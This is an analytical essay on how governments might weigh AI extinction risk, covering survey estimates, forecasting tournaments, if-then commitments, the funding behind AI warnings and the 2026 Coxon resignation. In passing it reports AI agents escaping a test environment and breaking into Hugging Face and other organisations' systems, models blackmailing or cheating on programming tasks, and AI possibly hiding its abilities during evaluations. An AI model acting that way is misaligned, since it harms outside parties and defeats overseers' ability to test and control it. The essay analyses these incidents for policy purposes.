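Economists have a standard rule for deciding whether to pay for protection against an uncertain loss. A measure is worth its cost if

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that expected loss that the measure would avert, and C is what the measure costs.

Suppose a government is considering a measure that would cost $50 billion (C) and avert 10% (r) of the expected loss from an AI catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost $10 trillion (L), roughly a tenth of annual world economic output. The measure breaks even when the probability of the catastrophe (p) equals C / (L × r), which is $50 billion / $1 trillion, or 5%.

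| Probability of the catastrophe | Expected loss averted | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | a loss of $49 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | a loss of $40 billion |
| 5% | $50 billion | breaks even |
| 10% | $100 billion | a gain of $50 billion |

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% should therefore reject the measure, and someone who puts it at 10% should adopt it, even if they agree about everything else. People argue less about r, but it matters just as much. If the measure averted only 1% of the expected loss, the probability of catastrophe would have to be about 50% for the measure to be worth adopting. If the measure made the danger worse, as some critics say of restrictions on AI development, no probability of catastrophe could justify it.

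The rule gives strange results when the loss is extinction. If L is $1,000 trillion, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.05%. Some philosophers count everyone who might ever have been born as part of the loss, which makes L practically unlimited and the threshold practically zero. Any measure then passes, whatever it costs, as long as it lowers the risk at all. A measure to speed AI up would also pass if someone claimed that AI might one day stop a plague that would otherwise kill everyone, so the rule can't guide a choice between the two.

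The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims, a line that opens the book chapter *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. This is compatible with the rule that higher stakes justify acting on a lower probability. A government can reasonably act on a 1% risk of extinction, provided it has good reason to think the figure is 1% and not one in a million.

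### Where the probabilities come from

Estimates of p(doom) come from asking people what they think, whereas some other probabilities come from counting. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday, and Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that anyone could check his sums.

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first survey, in 2016, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of machines better than people at every task would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading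 venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. Each person who reached the question on human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" saw one of three versions, chosen at random.

| Possible cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

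The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The answers are inconsistent, though. The group asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave a higher probability than the group asked about extinction from AI by any route, even though the second includes the first. Similar groups had done the same in 2022. Dates were even more sensitive to wording. Researchers gave 2047 as the date by which machines had an even chance of being able to do every *task* better than people, but 2116 for every *occupation*.

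The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. The organisers of a forecasting tournament asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Katja Grace, defending the surveys of researchers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), replies that nobody has repeated this result, that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought more about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. This is a fair defence of the researchers' sincerity, but it doesn't show that their estimates are accurate.

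Critics also suspect that worried researchers are more willing to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he read the questions and declined because many of them assumed the outlook of an "AI-doomer". AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. These points make it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result, but they also mean that many of the figures came from people who had given the question little thought. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

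Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the organisers asked the audience a version of the question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to attend, and the wording differed slightly from the researchers' version. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has given an estimate of over 10%. AI Impacts concedes that its question combines extinction with lesser disasters, so "a 5% chance of extinction" overstates what the median researcher said.

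The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who have good records of predicting events over short periods. The tournament was more demanding than a survey because participants explained their forecasts and tried to change one another's minds, and could earn money for doing it well. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side.

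Experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so their accuracy on nearer events gives no clear reason to favor either group. For another study, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked experts to assume that AI advances rapidly by 2030. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Quoting the 10% figure without the assumption and the definition changes the forecast.

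### The case against using these numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

Forecasters can estimate some risks by counting past cases, as car insurers do, but there is no suitable reference class for extinction by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

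A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid will strike, even though none has in recorded history, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI development and politics.

That leaves personal judgement, which people trust when the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good record may not help. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Her score is still nearly perfect, because few events are that unlikely and a mistaken forecast of 1% barely lowers her score when the event doesn't happen. It would take about a hundred million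 forecasts to show reliably that she is the worse forecaster under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

The claim that such errors are undetectable goes too far. Someone who looked only at a forecaster's 1% forecasts would become suspicious if none of about 300 had come true, because accurate forecasts would have given a 95% chance of at least one. But that would test the forecaster's judgement of other rare events, which might not carry over to extinction.

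They also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can be a sign of loyalty among people who work on AI safety. Even so, published estimates vary enormously. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows AI experts' estimates of extinction within five years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

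Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and reject those that make sense only if the risk is large, such as restricting AI development. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. Their case against false precision is convincing, but it doesn't tell governments what to do. A government that rejects the $50 billion measure in the example is implicitly judging the probability to be below 5%, even if it never states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. The AI researcher Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on their essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

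### Is the extinction argument unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues object instead that no observation could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, which holds that current training methods give AI systems alien preferences that will lead them to kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Under the theory, good behaviour from a chatbot is weak evidence, because its developers trained it to behave well, while blackmail or cheating on a programming task counts as support. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They add that most of the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares list is recognisably human, not alien.

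This complaint is partly right, because counting bad behaviour fully and good behaviour hardly at all is one of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation. But the human explanation is nearly as flexible, since people have done almost everything that an AI system might do. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence when it has been trained, just as an employer who had trained someone to be friendly would learn less from that person's smile.

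Defenders of the extinction argument reply that a prediction can be tested only against a rival prediction. Many people once said that AI would remain a set of narrow tools and would not pursue goals, and events can show whether they were right. But someone who expects equally powerful AI to turn out well may predict the same events right up to the end, so neither side can test its theory in advance. This is a good reply to people who confidently dismiss the danger, but it doesn't make the warning any better supported.

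Barnett and colleagues make a testable prediction that problems will appear in intermediate systems and developers will fix them. If the same problems kept returning in more capable systems despite determined efforts to remove them, that would count against it. If the repairs kept working as systems grew more powerful and more independent, Yudkowsky and Soares ought to become less confident. The charge of unfalsifiability is most damaging to people who are nearly certain of extinction, because someone who puts the chance at 5% relies much less on the theory.

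### When evidence may arrive too late

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence accumulates slowly about its dangers and which safeguards work. Governments risk being stuck with useless rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

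In the earlier example, suppose the probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. A government that spends its $50 billion now loses $49 billion in the first case and gains $50 billion in the second, an average gain of $0.5 billion. If it could find out which case it was in before deciding, it would act only in the second, and its average gain would be $25 billion. Waiting for evidence is therefore far better, provided the delay doesn't weaken the measure. If the delay halves the measure's effect, from 10% of the expected loss to 5%, the measure only breaks even in the second case, and waiting brings no gain.

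Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before any regulation tends to favour delay. Tobacco and oil companies asked for more research for decades while their products did harm. AI companies control much of the information about their own systems, and familiar harms are easier to study than new ones, so regulators who require a high standard of proof will systematically neglect some risks. The three want early rules that help produce evidence, for example by making developers register their models, report incidents and allow outsiders to assess risks.

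Not everyone who asks for evidence is stalling, and sometimes the evidence really is poor. The proposed reporting rules are attractive because the case for them does not depend on settling either point. They are far less burdensome than a halt to development, so a much smaller probability of harm justifies them, and the information reported can show whether stricter measures are needed.

### Deciding in advance what would count

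Governments and companies can also agree on a burdensome measure before they know whether they will need it. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called such agreements "if-then commitments". A developer might promise that if tests show a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, the company will not release the model until outside experts have tried and failed to bypass its safeguards. Several large AI companies have published policies like this.

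Under such a commitment, people who warn of a danger have to say what they expect to see before it arrives, and people who doubt them have to say what would change their minds. Nobody pays for the expensive measure unless the sign appears. Even if the test gave the wrong answer 20% of the time in the example above, a government that followed it would still gain about $15 billion on average, compared with $0.5 billion from acting without a test, provided the measure still worked by the time the result came.

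A useful commitment names the test, the score that triggers action, the action the company will take and the deadline, and it gives someone other than the developer the job of checking. A promise such as "If the model becomes dangerous, we will take appropriate steps" leaves the company to decide both what counts as dangerous and what to do about it. The triggering score also has to be somewhat below the dangerous level, so that the test detects a dangerous ability before anyone can use it to do serious harm. Unless a law or contract prevents it, a company can change its own commitment when a competitor gets ahead.

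Yudkowsky and Soares would not be satisfied even with a well-written commitment. If an AI system could hide its abilities during a test, or if the next version could go from harmless to unstoppable, no test would trigger the commitment in time. People who believe this think the only safe option is to stop beforehand, but if dangerous abilities develop gradually, as Barnett and colleagues expect, a sequence of tests should give enough notice.

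## Who produces the warnings about frontier AI, and who pays for them?

Scientists, employees of AI companies, campaign groups and research institutes produce most of the prominent warnings about frontier AI, and a small number of rich donors pay for much of the work. Critics say the people behind the warnings coordinate them. That accusation became much more prominent in September 2026, when a little-known researcher's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days.

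### How organisers make a public warning

Organisers start with a text, and a broad coalition usually needs a short one that asks for little, because every extra demand gives somebody a reason not to sign. The organisers of four well-known statements made different choices about length and demands.

| Statement | Organiser | What the signatories asked for | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI companies should "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 1,000 at first, later more than 30,000 |
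| Sentence on extinction, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war | More than 350 at first |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | About 800 at first, later more than 100,000 |
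| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave organisational support | The American government should slow the "frontier of automated AI development" | About 1,300 employees of AI companies |

The details of the letter "Pacing the Frontier" come from The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

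The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which committed them to nothing. None of them had signed the pause letter two months earlier, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Because that request was specific, anyone could see six months later that the companies had ignored it.

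Organisers then recruit well-known people whom different audiences trust. The superintelligence statement had the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for scientific weight, and Steve Bannon and Prince Harry to reach other audiences. Organisers also have to check the names, since an early list for the pause letter included Yann LeCun, who had not signed it. A long list shows that many people agree with a statement, but most of them may never have studied the question. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" at least worked at the companies concerned and were asking for limits on their own industry.

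Polls can show campaigners which wording persuades people, but not whether that wording is accurate. The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside its 2025 statement. At least one supporter of the cause has argued online that the public should first hear that everyone will probably die, and hear the qualifications only once the idea has caught on. Following that advice would inflate the threat even if the danger were real.

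Journalists often get the text early under an embargo, agreeing not to publish before a set time. Some groups also pay for persuasion. Public First Action, which favours AI regulation, announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

Lawmakers also hear warnings in private. *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a closed briefing on AI security in March 2026. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, but the lawsuit came up only briefly. Private briefings let officials ask frank questions, but outsiders can't correct what the speaker tells them.

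### Where the money comes from

Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's grant database lists about $5 million for the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and about $4 million in 2023. It also lists about $7.7 million for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, in 2020, and roughly $25 million between 2021 and 2023 for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might disobey.

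Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor. The Future of Life Institute got most of its wealth from a single gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens then worth about $665 million. According to The Stanford Review, the fund and the institute both support Encode AI, which lobbies for AI laws.

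Some prominent sources of warnings depend much less on these donors. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. METR, a research institute that tests what AI systems can do, doesn't charge AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to their models. Employees who sign open letters are paid by the companies they criticise.

AI companies pay for warnings as well. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a rival group. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a political committee that favours regulation, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

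Donors also pay for journalism about AI. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column for the conservative outlet The Blaze, Wilcox (2026) objects that Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The centre offers newsrooms grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more and has placed fellows at the Guardian and Fast Company. Wilcox is right that readers should know this, and they should also know when a newspaper has a deal with an AI company. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, licenses its content to OpenAI, as the Journal disclosed at the end of Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*.

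Several of these donors have ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led its $124 million investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz was an early backer. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties give the donors more than one interest in how governments regulate AI, though they don't show that the donors want to help Anthropic at its rivals' expense.

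### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. At both companies he worked on pretraining, when a model first learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He wasn't well known even among people who worry about AI. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher" in a Wall Street Journal profile, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

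On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced in a thread on X that he was leaving the industry. He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He denied that this was a marketing trick. He also said that senior people who choose their words carefully in public admit in private to being afraid, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, which gives most of the thread in Croatian. He hoped that American companies would agree to slow down together, and thought stopping a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

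Coxon published no documents or test results. He told the Journal that he rejects the word "whistleblower" because he was only repeating in public what researchers already discuss among themselves. His post was therefore evidence of what some insiders believe, but it gave outsiders almost no new information about the systems. Giving up equity suggests that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

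He made a more testable claim in his first interview with the Journal, saying that the industry was on course to match some of the most aggressive forecasts, in which events could be out of control by the end of 2027. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises the interview in Greek.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was "correct". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" at over 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Because his estimate covers the period to 2036, it does not fully support Coxon's date of about 2030. Another Anthropic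 employee, Samuel Marks, did say that extinction could come in the next few years.

Hubinger's support made the story much bigger because he still worked at Anthropic. Some readers took his post for a blunder and others for fear marketing ahead of the company's IPO, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Coxon's post had over 110 million views by then, and later passed 170 million. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it may be far lower. Within two days Coxon had also appeared on Fox News, CBS News and MSNBC, and in Wired and the Journal.

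Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) describes a broader reaction than earlier staff warnings had produced, including comments from lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. But a senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

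Senator Bernie Sanders organised a private briefing for senators of both parties on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers", as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. It was due on 16 September, and the speakers were to be Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). None of the three is sceptical about the danger.

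On 5 October Coxon appeared before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). By then his own forecast was stronger. He said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI". Menin also asked executives to estimate the chance of the worst case, according to Dugan's report of the hearing. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. But the difference matters a great deal to a government deciding how costly a precaution is worth taking.

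### Did someone coordinate the wave?

In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, an investigation for the conservative Washington Examiner, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. The Stanford Review went further, alleging a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government-ordered slowdown. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

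These critics rely on several facts that other people can check, and then infer a plan from them.

| Fact | Record behind it | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute support Encode, which helped with the employees' letter | Encode's own list of supporters | Donors were behind the letter |
| Several investigators of the Hugging Face attack once worked for effective altruist organisations | Public career histories | The investigation served the campaign |
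| The Journal published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, and three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes | Time stamps | Campaign groups planned the release |
| A public relations firm tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September | An email that Pirate Wires says it reviewed | Campaigners were managing him |
| Anthropic ranks high among the sources of donations to two congressmen who introduced AI bills | Campaign finance records | Anthropic's money influenced the bills |

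Coxon's publicity was clearly planned. A newspaper can't publish an interview about a resignation before the announcement unless someone has spoken to it in advance. A podcast speaker quoted in French in Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) infers, probably correctly, that the Journal had the story under embargo. Coxon told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. They quickly spread his post.

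When Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon on television whether he had worked with third parties, he replied, "Not at all." Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, later reported that the public relations firm DEY. had been arranging interviews for him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. If that report is right, his answer was misleading at best. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately replied to Pirate Wires.

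The firm's other clients have included Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who has fiercely criticised effective altruism. One unnamed source claimed that the firm had booked MIRI's president, Nate Soares, for interviews timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. The claim appears in a Pirate Wires post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a web forum as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. If true, it would show that other campaigners knew about the resignation and prepared for it, but it would not show that they had been running a campaign since July.

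The case for that larger plan is weak. The Stanford Review links Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, to effective altruism through their past jobs and donations. Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and the Review says Longview received $17.9 million from the fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster. But that fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley became a director. Adler's supposed link is the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and is therefore an unlikely place to prepare a campaign to slow it. Both men had worked at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation for why they would help AI employees organise.

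Other links are weaker still. Anyone can open an account on the Effective Altruism Forum, but the Review repeatedly treats having one as a sign of involvement. It also lists marriages and former romantic partners. It describes Tallinn as the founder and current leader of the Future of Life Institute, although he is one of several founders and Tegmark is its president. Federal law forbids companies to give their own money to candidates, so the contributions to the two congressmen listed under Anthropic's name must come from its employees or a political committee.

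The Hugging Face attack is also hard to explain as part of a plan. OpenAI's agents carried it out, and OpenAI disclosed it despite the embarrassment. Campaigners used the attack, as campaigners on any subject use events that seem to prove them right. They did not need to arrange it or know about it beforehand to do so.

Some coordination took place in the open. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of rival companies endorsed it within hours. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Those talks may explain the quick endorsements better than any network of nonprofits does.

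The personal ties matter most when one group has to judge another. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) objects to Anthropic choosing METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. METR began as part of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Amodei. That connection is a reasonable objection to calling METR fully independent, but friendship with Amodei would more likely make METR too lenient with Anthropic than too alarming about its models.

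Effective altruist organisations reject the picture of a disciplined movement. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, as saying that people misinterpret the movement's ideas and that global health and development has for many years received much more of its money than AI. Others pointed out that the movement has no leader. These replies are more effective against the caricature of a disciplined movement than against the accusation of coordination, because a small group can coordinate inside a movement that has no leader.

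The records show that many of these people share a belief, know one another, take money from the same donors and help one another get attention. A group like that could produce the events of the summer without a master plan. To show that there was a plan, critics would need evidence such as messages, budgets or instructions from before the events.

### Do journalists listen to the wrong experts?

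Other critics care less about who organised the publicity than about whom journalists chose to believe. The British magazine Prospect found it odd that a junior researcher had set off a panic with claims that Nick Bostrom and others had made for years, and complained that reporters hardly asked what the claims were based on. On 9 September, the presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* answered "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

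Emily Bender and Jack Stilgoe both in effect accuse reporters of criti-hype. Bender, a linguist, told the magazine that journalists too readily believe people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or doom, while critics are ignored or confined to a "sceptics box". Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that rules built around "a future fantasy" would leave today's technology and its owners ungoverned.

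Insiders know things that outsiders don't, including what unreleased systems can do and whether managers take safety tests seriously, so Coxon's account of what his colleagues believe deserves attention. But predicting extinction also requires judgements about politics, war, biology and how institutions respond to trouble, and training language models doesn't give anyone special skill in these. A reporter could have asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10%, what would lower it, and which of his past predictions had come true.

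Bender and Stilgoe's criticism has limits too. The harms that Prospect lists, such as lost jobs and stolen intellectual property, can be serious without making extinction less likely. Knowing about language or public policy also doesn't make someone a good judge of what AI systems will be able to do in 2030. Reporters need to consult several kinds of expert and ask all of them for evidence.

### What the funding explains

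Funding explains a good deal about how far a warning spreads. It pays for people to draft bills, answer reporters the same afternoon and be ready when an event puts their subject in the news. Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers when he posted, so he needed people with audiences to share his warning. But money can't explain why it spread so much further than others. Earlier in 2026, a safety researcher who left Anthropic to pursue poetry warned that the world was in peril and drew no comparable response. Coxon spoke after the Hugging Face attack, and a senior colleague immediately backed him.

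Funding can also distort the apparent balance of expert opinion without anyone lying. Suppose 20 of 100 experts think AI is very dangerous. A donor who shares their fear pays 16 of them, and 4 of the other 80, to study the subject full time. A reporter who calls all 20 full-time specialists will hear alarm from 80% of them, although only 20% of the experts are alarmed. An industry that hired mostly calm experts would make the field seem less worried than it is. If one donor funds five institutes, their agreement doesn't count as five independent confirmations, because the donor may have chosen them for their views.

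Knowing who produced or funded a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. If an institute reports that a model broke out of a test environment, other researchers can examine the logs or repeat the test, whoever paid for it. They can't check an unexplained p(doom) in the same way, so the speaker's interests and friendships deserve more weight in judging it.

Donors who fear AI have also funded research with reassuring findings. According to The Stanford Review, Coefficient Giving provides most of the funding for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose superforecasters gave one of the best-known low estimates of extinction risk from AI. Anyone who rejects research because Moskovitz funds it would have to reject that estimate too.

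## Do AI companies gain by calling their own products dangerous?

Companies seldom tell the public that their own products could cause a catastrophe. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done so since 2023, while their companies have spent enormous sums to make their products more powerful. People explain this in four ways.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Danger advertises power, since a system that could end civilisation could surely run an office | Vague warnings that peak around launches and fundraising and cost the company little |
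| Rules burden smaller rivals | Lobbying for expensive rules, especially ones that weaker competitors can't afford |
| Disclosure limits legal liability | Long, broad warnings in legal documents and careful wording elsewhere |
| The speakers believe what they say | The same warnings in private and before there was anything to sell, and some willingness to lose money over them |

All four explanations predict public warnings, so another warning doesn't help anyone choose between them. Better evidence comes from cases where acting on a warning would have hurt the company's interests.

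### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists have a standard account of why a company might want to be regulated. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, considered laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws and the bootleggers quietly contribute money, without the two groups needing to meet. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the technology investor Marc Andreessen cast AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives who want protection from competition as the bootleggers.

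A company can profit from a rule that costs it money. Suppose every AI developer has to buy a licence for $20 million a year, and ten small developers each make a profit of $5 million on $30 million in sales. The licence would make all ten unprofitable, so they close. If a large developer picks up half of their $300 million in sales and keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit, it gains $60 million. After paying $20 million for its own licence, it is $40 million better off.

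If the law exempts developers with sales below $500 million, the small ones stay in business and the large one simply loses $20 million. So when a big company supports a rule, the first thing to check is whether the rule applies to small companies. Yandle's theory also doesn't cover whether the Baptists are right about drink.

### GPT-2 in 2019

Critics often trace the idea that these warnings are advertising back to GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model that February and said the company would not release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". The main fear was that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. OpenAI instead released a version less than a tenth of the size.

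Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that most academics in the field thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get press attention. EFF, an American digital rights group, thought the subject deserved debate but objected to hinting at dangers without evidence.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the intervals gave the company time to study risks and benefits before each step. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several outside researchers reproduced the model wholly or partly during the year, and one of them, Connor Leahy, announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

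By November the evidence was mostly reassuring. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and in a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave text from a version half its size. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI thought its own detector, which caught about 95% of the model's text, wasn't accurate enough to rely on.

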